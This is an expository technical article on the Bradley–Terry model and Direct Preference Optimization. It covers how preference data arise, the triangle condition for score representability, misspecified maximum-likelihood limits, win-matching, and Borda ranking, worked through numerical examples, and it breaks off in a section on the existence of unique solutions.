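# What a misspecified Bradley–Terry fit converges to, and what DPO then optimises

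## Pairwise preferences, the Bradley–Terry model and DPO

Developers first train a large language model to continue text, then adjust it so that its responses suit the people who read them. Much of the data for this later stage consists of comparisons, in which a person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed how to fine-tune a model on such choices by minimising a single loss. Their method, DPO, rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a much older statistical model of paired comparisons. It assigns each competitor a number, and the probability that one competitor beats another depends only on the difference between their numbers.

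### How preference data arise

One item of data consists of a prompt, two responses and one judgement. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues collected candidate summaries of Reddit posts from several sources, including the model in training, its starting version and the posters' own summaries. Hired evaluators chose the better summary in each pair, and the team released 64,832 such comparisons. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on the InstructGPT models, describes a faster procedure in which labelers ranked between four and nine responses at a time. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 comparisons, so each prompt yielded between 6 and 36. Rafailov and colleagues used a dialogue dataset from Anthropic with 170,000 conversations, each ending in two responses and a label for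 the preferred one.

People often disagree about which response is better. The InstructGPT labelers agreed on 72.6% of comparisons, and the researchers on the summarisation project agreed among themselves on 73%. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports that its authors agreed only about 60% of the time when comparing four outputs, and that such questions have no clear right answer, especially when the outputs are similar.

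A theory of these data therefore needs probabilities. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, treat each label as one toss of a biased coin, where the bias is the share of human raters who prefer response y to response y′. More generally, let P(y≻y′) be the probability that a rater prefers y to y′ in a randomly drawn judgement. This allows for both disagreement between raters and inconsistency in a single rater. For a single prompt with K candidate responses, these probabilities form a K×K preference matrix P. Opposite entries sum to one, P(y≻y′) + P(y′≻y) = 1, and the diagonal entries equal 1/2.

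Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, start from the same matrix and add a sampling distribution μ. They draw both responses in a pair independently from μ, so the pair (y,y′) has probability μ(y)μ(y′). In practice μ depends on what produced the candidates, such as a deployed language model. So far P can be any matrix of probabilities whose opposite entries sum to one.

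### The Bradley–Terry model

The Bradley–Terry model restricts P by assuming that each response has a score r(y) and that

P(y≻y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The logistic function σ maps any real number to a probability, with σ(0) = 1/2. Solving for the difference gives an equivalent statement in terms of the log-odds f:

f(y,y′) = log[P(y≻y′) / P(y′≻y)] = r(y) − r(y′).

A third version uses strengths γ(y) = exp(r(y)). The probability that y wins is then γ(y)/(γ(y) + γ(y′)), its share of the combined strength.

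Ernst Zermelo published the model in the late 1920s, interpreting its strengths as the playing strengths of competitors. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) recounts. In 1959, R. Duncan Luce reached it from psychology, using the axiom that the relative chance of choosing one option over another does not depend on what else is on offer. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) mentions a further justification, which is that among all probabilities that give each competitor the same average result, the Bradley–Terry probabilities have the greatest total entropy and in that sense add the least further structure. These arguments make the model a natural default, but none of them is evidence that human judgements of text obey it.

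In a small example that the model fits perfectly, three responses U, V and W have strengths 4, 2 and 1, so their scores are log 4 ≈ 1.386, log 2 ≈ 0.693 and 0. The model then gives P(U≻V) = 4/6 ≈ 0.67, P(V≻W) = 2/3 ≈ 0.67 and P(U≻W) = 4/5 = 0.80. The log-odds of these three probabilities, which are 0.693, 0.693 and 1.386, are enough to recover the scores.

With real data one has counts of wins. Write N(y,y′) for the number of recorded judgements in which y beat y′. The log-likelihood of a set of scores is

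ℓ(r) = Σ N(y,y′) log σ(r(y) − r(y′)),

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different responses, and maximum likelihood chooses the scores that make ℓ(r) largest. As Fang and colleagues point out, this is ordinary logistic regression in which each comparison has the value +1 for one response, −1 for the other and 0 for the rest. Suppose that evaluators judged each pair from the example 300 times and that wins fell in exactly the expected proportions, 200 to 100, 200 to 100 and 240 to 60. The contribution of each pair to ℓ(r) is largest when the model's probability equals the observed share of wins. The scores 1.386, 0.693 and 0 achieve this for all three pairs at once, so they maximise the whole sum.

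Adding the same constant to every score leaves all the differences unchanged, so (0.693, 0, −0.693) and (1.386, 0.693, 0) give the same model. Comparisons between responses to one prompt therefore determine that prompt's scores only up to a constant, which can differ from prompt to prompt. Statisticians usually remove the ambiguity by making the scores sum to zero or by setting one of them to zero. The InstructGPT team shifted its scores so that human-written demonstrations had a mean score of zero.

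A finite maximum also requires enough variety in the outcomes. If U won every recorded comparison, raising its score would always increase the likelihood, so no finite score would be best. Azar and colleagues stress that this happens easily with few judgements per pair. A response that people truly prefer 80% of the time may well win all of a handful of comparisons. The derivations below assume that finite best-fitting scores exist.

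### Rewarding a policy while keeping it near its starting point

Scores alone do not produce text. A language model is a policy π, which gives each possible response y to a prompt a probability π(y). To use the scores, a developer looks for a policy that tends to produce high-scoring responses while staying close to a reference policy π_ref, usually the model as it stood before preference training. The standard measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

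KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π_ref(y)].

The KL divergence is zero when π and π_ref are the same and positive otherwise (Gibbs' inequality). It is infinite if π gives any probability to a response that has zero probability under π_ref. It is asymmetric because it averages over responses from π.

The KL-regularised objective subtracts a multiple of this divergence from the expected score:

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β KL(π‖π_ref).

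A large β keeps the policy close to π_ref. Azar and colleagues write τ for β, while Chen and colleagues use β for its inverse. Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to discourage the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of response and to keep its outputs similar to those on which the fitted scores are reliable.

The best policy has a closed form. First collect both parts of the objective in one sum:

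J(π) = −β Σ π(y) { log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] − r(y)/β }.

Next define a new distribution by reweighting the reference policy,

π_r(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β),

where dividing by Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms gives log π_ref(y) + r(y)/β = log π_r(y) + log Z, and substituting this into the braces leaves

J(π) = −β KL(π‖π_r) + β log Z.

Only the first term depends on π. By Gibbs' inequality, its maximum is zero, reached when π = π_r. The optimal policy is therefore proportional to π_ref·exp(r/β), and the objective's value there is β log Z. The argument doesn't depend on where r comes from, so the formula holds for any score.

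With a uniform reference policy over U, V and W and β = 1, the optimal policy is proportional to the strengths 4, 2 and 1, so the probabilities are about 0.571, 0.286 and 0.143. Its expected score is 0.990 and its divergence from the reference is 0.143, so the objective is 0.847. The uniform policy would give an objective of 0.693. Always producing U would raise the expected score to 1.386, but the divergence would rise to 1.099 and the objective would be only 0.288. Halving β to 0.5 squares the strengths to 16, 4 and 1, which changes the optimal probabilities to about 0.76, 0.19 and 0.05.

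### From the optimum to the DPO loss

Rafailov and colleagues read the same formula in the other direction. Solving it for the score gives

r(y) = β log[π_r(y)/π_ref(y)] + β log Z.

The first term on the right is the implicit reward, the score that one can read off a policy and its reference. The second term is awkward on its own, because Z sums over every possible response and nobody can compute it for a language model. However, Z is the same for all responses to a prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model depends only on differences. Substituting the expression for r into σ(r(y) − r(y′)) therefore cancels Z:

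P(y≻y′) = σ( β log[π_r(y)/π_ref(y)] − β log[π_r(y′)/π_ref(y′)] ).

In the example with β = 1, the implicit rewards are about 0.539, −0.154 and −0.847. Each is 0.847 below the original score, so the differences between them are unchanged. The substitution discards exactly the constant that the comparisons could not determine. Rafailov and colleagues prove in general that if π_ref gives every response nonzero probability, then among all the scores that differ only by a constant per prompt, exactly one is the implicit reward of some policy.

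The last step treats the policy itself as the unknown. Let y_w be the response that won a recorded comparison and y_l the one that lost. The DPO loss is the negative log-likelihood of the data, averaged over comparisons:

L(π) = −E[ log σ( β log[π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] − β log[π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)] ) ].

To evaluate the DPO loss, a developer needs only the probabilities that the trained model and the frozen reference give to two known responses. At the start, when π = π_ref, the argument of σ is zero and each comparison contributes log 2 ≈ 0.693. A gradient step then raises the log-probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, with a weight proportional to σ(implicit reward of y_l − implicit reward of y_w). This weight is the probability that the current policy implicitly assigns to the wrong outcome, so comparisons it already predicts correctly and with confidence have little effect. The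 loss constrains only the ratio of the two probabilities. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) observe in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* that both responses can become less likely even while the winner's probability rises relative to the loser's.

### The two-stage alternative

DPO shortens an existing procedure, two-stage reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the first stage of RLHF, developers train a separate network, the reward model, to score responses to prompts, using the Bradley–Terry likelihood. In the second, the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm, typically proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts the policy to increase the score minus the KL penalty. This second stage takes a lot of compute because the policy must generate new text throughout training. It also requires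 delicate tuning, according to *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025).

DPO doesn't need a separate reward model or generate text during training. In the original experiments, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, it did at least as well as PPO. When GPT-4 compared summaries of Reddit posts, it chose DPO's over the human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO's at its best setting.

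In theory, minimising the DPO loss gives the same policy as fitting Bradley–Terry scores and then solving the KL-regularised problem exactly, because each score has its optimal policy and each policy has its implicit reward. Azar and colleagues prove that this equivalence holds even when the Bradley–Terry model is false, provided that best-fitting scores exist. As Gopalan and colleagues emphasise, it also requires a policy class that can express every distribution over responses, which real networks cannot do. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) also treats the equivalence as conditional. Regression losses such as REBEL's also use differences of log-probability ratios, but fit them by squared error.

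### When no score generated the data

Most of the derivation, including the formula for the optimum and its inversion, is algebra that holds for any score r. The exception is the equation P(y≻y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), an empirical claim about human judgement that may be false. Scores that satisfy it exist only when the log-odds of different pairs are consistent with one another. Ten responses to one prompt have 45 pairwise probabilities, but a Bradley–Terry model has only nine free parameters for them, so most preference matrices fall outside the model. Fang and colleagues give the example of rock–paper–scissors, where each option beats one rival and loses to the other.

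A statistical model is misspecified when no setting of its parameters reproduces the distribution that generated the data. Wills and colleagues distinguish misspecification from two other problems that can look similar in practice. A larger network helps when the current one is too small to express the right scores, and more data helps when there are too few judgements to estimate them. Neither remedy fixes a misspecified Bradley–Terry model, because no set of scores reproduces the preference distribution.

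The DPO loss is still well defined for such data. With unlimited judgements, the observed win frequencies approach P, and the loss becomes an average over pairs drawn from μ, where P can be any preference matrix. Minimising this loss still produces a policy with an implicit reward. The remaining question is which scores the minimum corresponds to when no score r generated the judgements.

This example uses three responses, A, B and C, to a single prompt. The probabilities are invented, and each entry is the probability that a judgement favours the response in the row over the one in the column.

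| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| **B** | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| **C** | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

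## When pairwise preferences can be written as score differences

No set of Bradley–Terry scores reproduces the table for A, B and C. Raters prefer A to B and A to C at the same rate, 60%, so B and C would need the same score, somewhat below A's. Raters would then split evenly between B and C, but in the table they choose B over C 95% of the time. A similar check on every group of three responses shows whether a preference matrix has Bradley–Terry scores.

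### The triangle condition

For any three responses, the triangle sum adds the log-odds on the way round from y1 to y2 to y3 and back again:

f(y1,y2) + f(y2,y3) + f(y3,y1).

Wills and colleagues call this sum the curl. They prove that Bradley–Terry scores exist exactly when it is zero for every triple.

One direction of the proof is a cancellation. If f(y,y′) = r(y) − r(y′) for some score r, the triangle sum becomes

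[r(y1) − r(y2)] + [r(y2) − r(y3)] + [r(y3) − r(y1)] = 0,

because each score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign.

For the converse, suppose that every triangle sum is zero. Pick any response y0 and define s(y) = f(y,y0), the log-odds of y against y0. The triangle formed by y, y′ and y0 gives

f(y,y′) + f(y′,y0) + f(y0,y) = 0.

Reversing a pair flips the sign of its log-odds, so f(y0,y) = −s(y), and rearranging gives f(y,y′) = s(y) − s(y′). The function s is therefore a Bradley–Terry score. Choosing a different y0 adds the same constant to every value of s without changing the differences.

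This argument uses only the triangles that contain y0. With n responses there are (n−1)(n−2)/2 of them, and if their sums are all zero, the sums around all other triangles are zero too. Counting parameters gives the same number, since subtracting the n−1 free scores from the n(n−1)/2 free probabilities leaves (n−1)(n−2)/2. The probabilities must therefore satisfy one equation for three responses and 36 for ten.

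The condition requires every probability to lie strictly between 0 and 1, because a unanimous preference has infinite log-odds. It also applies to the whole matrix, but a dataset may contain only part of it. If nobody compares A with C, some set of scores fits the other two probabilities perfectly, whatever they are. A dataset with one pair per prompt, like the Anthropic dialogues, contains no triangles, so its comparisons within a prompt cannot be used to detect a violation, even when the underlying matrix is far from Bradley–Terry.

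The triangle condition is much older than preference training. According to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, Good derived the model in 1955 from the "transitivity of odds", and Luce and Suppes later stated the same requirement as a product rule:

P(y1≻y2) P(y2≻y3) P(y3≻y1) = P(y1≻y3) P(y3≻y2) P(y2≻y1).

Each side is the probability that three independent judgements form a cycle in one direction. Under a Bradley–Terry model, noisy judgements still sometimes form a cycle, but both directions are equally likely. For A, B and C, the two products are 0.6 × 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.228 and 0.6 × 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.012, so one direction is 19 times as likely as the other. The triangle sum is the log of this ratio, log 19 ≈ 2.94.

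The same survey motivates the rule with an argument by Jech (1983). Suppose A and C never meet and must be compared through B. A wins the comparison if A beats B and B beats C, C wins if both results go the other way, and any other outcome is inconclusive. In the example, A wins with probability 0.57 and C with probability 0.02, so the odds in favour of A are 28.5 to 1. The triangle condition requires a direct comparison of A with C to give the same odds, but the direct odds in the table are only 1.5 to 1.

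### Majority cycles, strong transitivity and exact scores

The triangle condition is easily confused with weaker requirements, partly because "representable by a reward model" has more than one meaning. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) say that a reward model captures a set of preferences if it gives y a higher score than y′ whenever a majority prefers y to y′, regardless of the size of that majority. They prove that, if there are no ties, a reward model can do this exactly when there is no majority cycle, or Condorcet cycle, which is a loop of responses in which a majority prefers each one to the next. They also show that any longer cycle implies one among three responses.

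The scores 3, 2 and 1 capture the preferences over A, B and C in this ordinal sense, because a majority prefers A to both B and C, and B to C. These preferences contain no cycle, yet no Bradley–Terry scores reproduce their probabilities. So the absence of a majority cycle does not guarantee that such scores exist, although a cycle does rule them out.

Strong transitivity lies between these conditions. Take three responses i, j and k such that a majority prefers i to j and j to k. Strong transitivity requires

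P(i≻k) ≥ max{P(i≻j), P(j≻k)},

so the preference across the whole range must be at least as strong as either step within it. As Fang and colleagues explain, this holds in a wide family of models based on score differences, including the Bradley–Terry model. It also excludes majority cycles. With P(A≻B) = 0.60 and P(B≻C) = 0.95 fixed, the three conditions allow the following values for the remaining pair.

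| Condition | Values allowed for P(A≻C) |
|---|---|
| No majority cycle | 0.50 or more |
| Strong transitivity | 0.95 or more |
| Bradley–Terry scores | exactly 28.5/29.5 ≈ 0.966 |

The actual value, 0.60, meets only the weakest of these requirements. Even a matrix that satisfies strong transitivity may have no Bradley–Terry scores that reproduce it. If all three probabilities were 0.60, strong transitivity would hold, but the Bradley–Terry model would require P(A≻C) to be about 0.69.

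Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, use an even majority cycle, in which raters prefer each of three responses to the next with probability 2/3. The log-odds on each side are log 2, so the triangle sum is 3 log 2 ≈ 2.08. By this measure A, B and C are further from a Bradley–Terry model than the even cycle is, even though they have a clear majority order. A search only for majority cycles would miss them. Dong and colleagues also vary the features that a reward model receives. If two of the three responses have identical features, the model must score them equally, although raters prefer one of them two-thirds of the time. Richer features remove that error, but the triangle sum stays at 3 log 2, so some loss remains whatever scores the model assigns.

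Some strongly transitive preferences cannot be written as score differences even if another increasing curve replaces the logistic function. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons*, prove that for any number of items from four upwards, there are strongly transitive matrices for which the average squared error per entry exceeds a fixed constant under every choice of curve and scores.

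To show how such preferences might arise, Shah and colleagues imagine someone choosing between cars 1 to 4, which travel 20, 18, 12 and 6 kilometres per litre and are less comfortable in that order. When two cars differ by at least 10 kilometres per litre, the buyer always picks the more economical one. Otherwise the choice depends on comfort, with some randomness. The buyer prefers car 1 to car 2 with probability 6/8, car 3 to car 4 with probability 5/8, and car 1 to car 3 with probability 7/8, but always prefers car 2 to car 4. If scores existed, the first two probabilities would imply r(1) − r(2) > r(3) − r(4). Adding r(2) − r(3) to both sides gives r(1) − r(3) > r(2) − r(4), so the buyer would have to prefer car 1 to car 3 at least as strongly as car 2 to car 4, but the probabilities are 7/8 and 1.

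### How consistent raters produce preferences without scores

The buyer has two criteria, and which one matters depends on the pair. Disagreement between people can have the same effect even if each of them is perfectly consistent. The three-response example arises from a population in which everybody has a strict ranking:

| Share of raters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 55% | A, B, C |
| 5% | A, C, B |
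| 40% | B, C, A |

The first two groups put A above both B and C, which gives 60% for each of those pairs. The first and last groups put B above C, which gives 95%.

For example, A might be a one-line answer, B a full explanation, and C the same explanation with a small mistake. Sixty per cent of people prefer the short answer to either explanation. The other 40% want the detail enough to prefer even the faulty explanation to the short answer. Nearly everyone prefers B to C, though few may care much about the difference. A Bradley–Terry model has to represent each of these preference rates by the difference between two scores. B and C would need equal scores to match the identical splits against A, but very different scores to match the near-unanimous preference for B over C.

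The even cycle can also arise when each individual's preferences are consistent. Liu and colleagues obtain it from three equal-sized groups with the rankings y1, y2, y3; y2, y3, y1; and y3, y1, y2. Two of the three groups prefer y1 to y2, two prefer y2 to y3, and two prefer y3 to y1.

Even if each rater follows a Bradley–Terry model, their pooled preferences may not follow one. Dong and colleagues define pooled preferences by giving each rater personal scores and averaging the raters' probabilities. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) contains a numerical example with two equally common types of user. One type gives three responses the rewards 6, 1 and 2, and the other gives them 3, 9 and 2. The resulting probabilities are as follows.

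| | First type | Second type | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **P(y1≻y2)** | 0.993 | 0.002 | 0.498 |
| **P(y2≻y3)** | 0.269 | 0.999 | 0.634 |
| **P(y1≻y3)** | 0.982 | 0.731 | 0.857 |

The triangle sum is zero for each type but about −1.25 for the average. The average also violates strong transitivity, because a bare majority prefers y2 to y1 and a large majority prefers y1 to y3, but the majority that prefers y2 to y3 is smaller than the one that prefers y1 to y3.

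This happens because pooling raters averages their probabilities, not their log-odds. The logistic function is curved, so the log-odds of an average probability generally differ from the average of the log-odds. If the two types' log-odds were averaged instead, the triangle sum would still be zero and the average rewards would serve as scores. The strict rankings above are the limiting case as the gaps between Bradley–Terry raters' scores grow.

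Some majority cycles arise instead because only a small number of people were asked. Liu and colleagues consider a panel of at least three people who rank n responses independently. They assume that each person ranks from the top down, choosing each response from those remaining with probability proportional to a positive weight λ(y). If the weights stay within fixed bounds, the probability of a majority cycle within the panel approaches one exponentially fast as n grows. They conclude that, with high probability, reward models will fail to represent human preferences.

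That conclusion holds for the panel, but not for the population it was drawn from. Under this ranking model, a randomly chosen person puts y above y′ with probability λ(y)/(λ(y) + λ(y′)), which is the Bradley–Terry formula. As the panel grows, its pairwise shares therefore approach a matrix that has scores. In the population of 55%, 5% and 40%, by contrast, the triangle sum is non-zero, and asking more people only gives a more precise estimate of it.

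### Independent winners and losers

Comparison data can also have an exact Bradley–Terry form for reasons that have little to do with the raters. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the finished dataset. Let p(y,y′) be the probability that y beats y′ in a randomly chosen record. Among the records that contain this pair, the odds that y wins are p(y,y′)/p(y′,y).

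Now suppose that the winner in each record comes from a distribution p+ and the loser, independently, from a distribution p−. The odds become

p(y,y′)/p(y′,y) = p+(y) p−(y′) / [p+(y′) p−(y)] = h(y)/h(y′), with h(y) = p+(y)/p−(y).

Odds equal to a ratio of strengths are precisely what the Bradley–Terry model requires. The dataset therefore has Bradley–Terry scores, and they are

r(y) = log[p+(y)/p−(y)].

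Pukdee and colleagues also prove a partial converse. Suppose the preferences have a Bradley–Terry score r, and μ is any distribution that gives every response positive probability. If losers are drawn from μ and winners are drawn independently from the distribution proportional to μ·exp(r), then by the formula above the new dataset has the score r plus a constant, and so the same preference probabilities as the original. The converse is partial because it shows only that some dataset with independent winners and losers has these preferences, not that the original dataset was of that kind.

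Ordinary annotation almost never produces independent winners and losers. Suppose a developer draws two responses from μ and asks a rater to choose. Independence would require p(y,y) p(y′,y′) = p(y,y′) p(y′,y), since both sides would factor into the same four terms. Drawing the same response twice has probability μ(y)², so the left side is μ(y)² μ(y′)². The right side is 4 μ(y)² μ(y′)² P(y≻y′) P(y′≻y), because the two responses can come up in either order. The sides are equal only if P(y≻y′) = 1/2. So whenever raters have any preference, the loser carries information about the winner. If a strong response lost, for example, its opponent was probably strong too.

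Dependence between winners and losers is, on its own, weak evidence that the Bradley–Terry model is misspecified. Comparisons of U, V and W fit the model perfectly, yet they would fail a test of independence given enough data. Pukdee and colleagues treat strong dependence, for example when someone writes the winner by editing the loser, as a sign that the model may be wrong, and they mention standard statistical tests of independence. Where the data contain triangles, the triangle sums are a more direct check.

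Developers can deliberately make winners and losers independent by taking all the winners from a good generator and all the losers from a bad one, as Pukdee and colleagues point out. The score log(p+/p−) then measures how much more typical a response is of the recorded winners than of the recorded losers, rather than how much people prefer it. Suppose that the good generator answers a prompt with bullet points 80% of the time and in plain prose 20% of the time, and that the bad generator does the reverse. The two scores differ by log(0.8/0.2) − log(0.2/0.8) = log 16, so the fitted model predicts that the bulleted answer will win 94% of comparisons. But nobody has compared the two answers, and readers who did might prefer the prose.

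*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) sets out the further assumptions needed to read a score as human judgement. Each response to a prompt must have a single fixed utility, and the randomness in the labels must come from annotators' biases, with a logistic distribution. The fitted score is then the utility up to a constant. A dataset built from two generators can have exactly the same preference matrix, so the model's fit cannot establish whether the scores reflect human judgement. Establishing that requires knowing how the developers chose the pairs and who, if anyone, judged them.

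## The scores that maximum likelihood converges to when no scores fit

No set of scores reproduces the preferences over A, B and C, but maximum likelihood still returns a set. As judgements accumulate, the fitted scores converge to fixed values called the pseudo-true scores. Peter Huber in 1967 and Halbert White in 1982 developed the general theory of such limits. For the Bradley–Terry model, the theory gives a simple condition on how often each response wins.

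### Maximum likelihood under a wrong model

Suppose that observations come from a distribution p, and that a statistician fits a family of distributions q_θ, none of which equals p. As the number of observations grows, the average negative log-likelihood approaches its expected value under p. Adding and subtracting log p splits that value in two:

E_p[−log q_θ] = H(p) + KL(p‖q_θ), where H(p) = −E_p[log p].

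The entropy H(p) measures how unpredictable the observations are and does not depend on θ, so maximum likelihood ends up choosing the member of the family with the smallest KL(p‖q_θ). If the family contains p, this minimum is zero and the method recovers p. Otherwise the minimum is positive, and the estimates converge to the closest member of the family if that member is unique and some technical conditions hold.

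Suppose one coin lands heads 20% of the time and another 80%, but the model assumes both have the same bias. If each coin accounts for half of the tosses, the estimate converges to 50%, which is wrong for both. If the first coin accounts for three-quarters of the tosses, the estimate converges to 35%. The limit therefore depends on both each coin's bias and its share of the tosses.

In the Bradley–Terry case, pairs of responses take the place of the coins. Let w(y,y′) be the share of comparisons that are between y and y′, counting each unordered pair once, so that the shares sum to one. Write P̂(y≻y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)) for the fitted probability. With unlimited judgements, the loss is

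L(r) = Σ w(y,y′) { −P(y≻y′) log P̂(y≻y′) − P(y′≻y) log P̂(y′≻y) }.

Splitting the term for each pair in the same way gives

L(r) = Σ w(y,y′) H(P(y≻y′)) + Σ w(y,y′) KL(P(y≻y′)‖P̂(y≻y′)).

Here H and KL are for two-outcome distributions, so KL(p‖q) = p log(p/q) + (1−p) log[(1−p)/(1−q)]. The first sum is the loss of a predictor that uses the exact preference matrix, which is positive because individual judgements vary. The second sum is the excess loss, and only this part depends on the scores. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats.

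Pukdee and colleagues prove this decomposition for any distribution of winners and losers. They contrast the Bradley–Terry loss with the loss of a model for the complete records, which would also have to predict which responses appear in the data. The Bradley–Terry loss doesn't include this prediction and uses the frequency of each pair only as a weight. A pair that nobody compares has zero weight, so its fitted probability comes entirely from scores fitted to other pairs.

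The divergence takes the true preference as its first argument and the fitted preference as its second. The KL penalty on a policy reverses this order, because in KL(π‖π_ref) the distribution being adjusted comes first. Papers use labels such as "forward", "reverse" and "projection" inconsistently, so it is safer to check the order of the arguments. With the true preference first, the divergence grows without limit as the fitted probability P̂ of an outcome that occurs approaches zero. Maximum likelihood therefore avoids confident mistakes, even if that means making many moderate ones.

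### Fitted wins equal actual wins

At the minimum, a small change in any one score leaves the loss unchanged to first order. Since the derivative of log σ(t) is 1 − σ(t), raising r(y) changes the loss from the pair (y,y′) at the rate w(y,y′)[P̂(y≻y′) − P(y≻y′)]. Setting the total for y to zero gives

Σ w(y,y′) P̂(y≻y′) = Σ w(y,y′) P(y≻y′),

where both sums run over the opponents y′ of y. The right-hand side is the rate at which y actually wins comparisons, and the left-hand side is the rate that the fitted model predicts. Maximum likelihood makes the two equal for every response.

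The same rule holds for a finite dataset. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, state it for sports teams, where each team's expected number of wins must equal its actual number. If the model also includes a home advantage, the expected total number of home wins must equal the actual total too. The equivalent for text would be an advantage for the response a rater sees first. This can correct for presentation order, but each response still has a single score.

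Once the pair frequencies are fixed, the scores depend only on each response's total wins, not on which opponents it beat. Two very different preference matrices can therefore give the same scores. For the same reason, matching the totals does not mean the model predicts any individual pair correctly.

### The fits for A, B and C and for the even cycle

Suppose the three pairs of A, B and C are equally common. Over one comparison of each pair, A wins 0.60 + 0.60 = 1.20 times on average, B wins 0.40 + 0.95 = 1.35 times, and C wins 0.40 + 0.05 = 0.45 times. Let x be the fitted probability that A beats B. Matching A's wins requires P̂(A≻C) = 1.20 − x, and matching B's wins requires P̂(B≻C) = 0.35 + x. C's wins then match automatically.

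The three fitted probabilities must also come from scores, so their triangle sum must be zero:

log[x/(1−x)] + log[(0.35+x)/(0.65−x)] = log[(1.20−x)/(x−0.20)].

The solution is x ≈ 0.444. B's score is then about 0.22 above A's and 1.35 above C's.

| Pair | True probability | Fitted probability | KL(true‖fitted), nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A over B** | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.049 |
| **A over C** | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.059 |
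| **B over C** | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.099 |

The average divergence is about 0.069 nats per comparison. Predicting directly from the matrix gives a loss of 0.515, and giving all three responses equal scores gives 0.693. The best scores reach 0.584, achieving about 61% of the possible improvement over equal scores.

The model gets the direction of one preference wrong. It scores B above A, although 60% of raters prefer A to B, because B beats C much more often than A does. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A more often than the model predicts, each by about 0.156 in probability. Each response therefore wins more than predicted against one opponent and equally less than predicted against the other, so the errors cancel in its total. When the three pairs are equally common, win-matching always produces this cycle of equal errors.

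The fitted scores depend on the order of the arguments in the divergence. Minimising the average of KL(P̂‖P) instead would put B's score about 0.25 above A's and 1.71 above C's. The fitted preference for B over C would rise from 0.79 to 0.85, and the one for A over C from 0.76 to 0.81.

In the even cycle, each response beats one opponent with probability 2/3 and the other with probability 1/3. Over one comparison of each pair, every response wins exactly once on average. Equal scores predict the same totals, so they are the maximum likelihood solution, and the model gives every pair a probability of 1/2. The excess loss is

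KL(2/3‖1/2) = log 2 − H(2/3) ≈ 0.693 − 0.637 = 0.057 nats.

The excess is smaller than for A, B and C, but in the even cycle it equals the entire possible improvement. Raters there have a clear preference within every pair, yet the fitted model is the same as if they had chosen at random.

### Why the fit ranks responses by Borda score

The win-matching condition takes a simpler form under independent draws from μ, where the weight of the pair (y,y′) is proportional to μ(y)μ(y′). Assume that μ gives every response positive probability. The factor μ(y) appears in every term of the condition for y, so it cancels. Adding μ(y)/2 to both sides accounts for the draws in which y meets itself, and gives

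Σ μ(y′) σ(r(y) − r(y′)) = Σ μ(y′) P(y≻y′),

where both sums now include every response. The right-hand side is the μ-weighted Borda score of y, B(y), which is the probability that a rater prefers y to an opponent drawn from μ. The name comes from a voting rule that ranks candidates in a similar way.

To read off the ranking, define

G(t) = Σ μ(y′) σ(t − r(y′)).

G(t) is the win rate the fitted model predicts for a response with score t against opponents from μ. The condition becomes G(r(y)) = B(y). G is the same for every response and is strictly increasing because σ is, so for any two responses y and z, r(y) > r(z) exactly when B(y) > B(z). The fitted scores therefore rank responses by Borda score, whether or not the Bradley–Terry model is true. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* gives a similar proof and credits the original result to Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell.

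Equal weights on the three pairs of A, B and C correspond to a uniform μ. The Borda scores, including the half-wins from self-comparisons, are then 0.567 for A, 0.617 for B and 0.317 for C. B comes first, as in the numerical fit.

The theorem determines the order of the scores but not their spacing. Since the slope of σ never exceeds 1/4, neither does the slope of G, so the difference between two fitted scores is at least four times the difference between their Borda scores. B leads C by 0.30 in Borda score and by 1.35 in fitted score. The ratio tends to be larger when the scores are far apart, because σ is flatter at large differences.

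This proof requires independent draws. If some pairs of responses are compared unusually often, each response has its own mixture of opponents and so its own version of G. A response that mostly faces weak opponents can then win more often than another and still have a lower score. Even under independent draws, B(y) depends on μ, so changing μ can change the ranking.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) show in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that RLHF with no limit on distance from the reference policy coincides with the Borda voting rule. They also point out that a leaderboard such as Chatbot Arena, which fits one Bradley–Terry model to the votes of many different users, in effect uses Borda scores. On that reading, a highly ranked model has a good overall record against the other models, but a majority of users might still prefer a lower-ranked one in a direct comparison.

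### When a unique finite solution exists

The derivation assumed that the loss has a minimum at finite scores. Uniqueness is the easier part. If one changes the scores in the direction v, the curvature of the loss is

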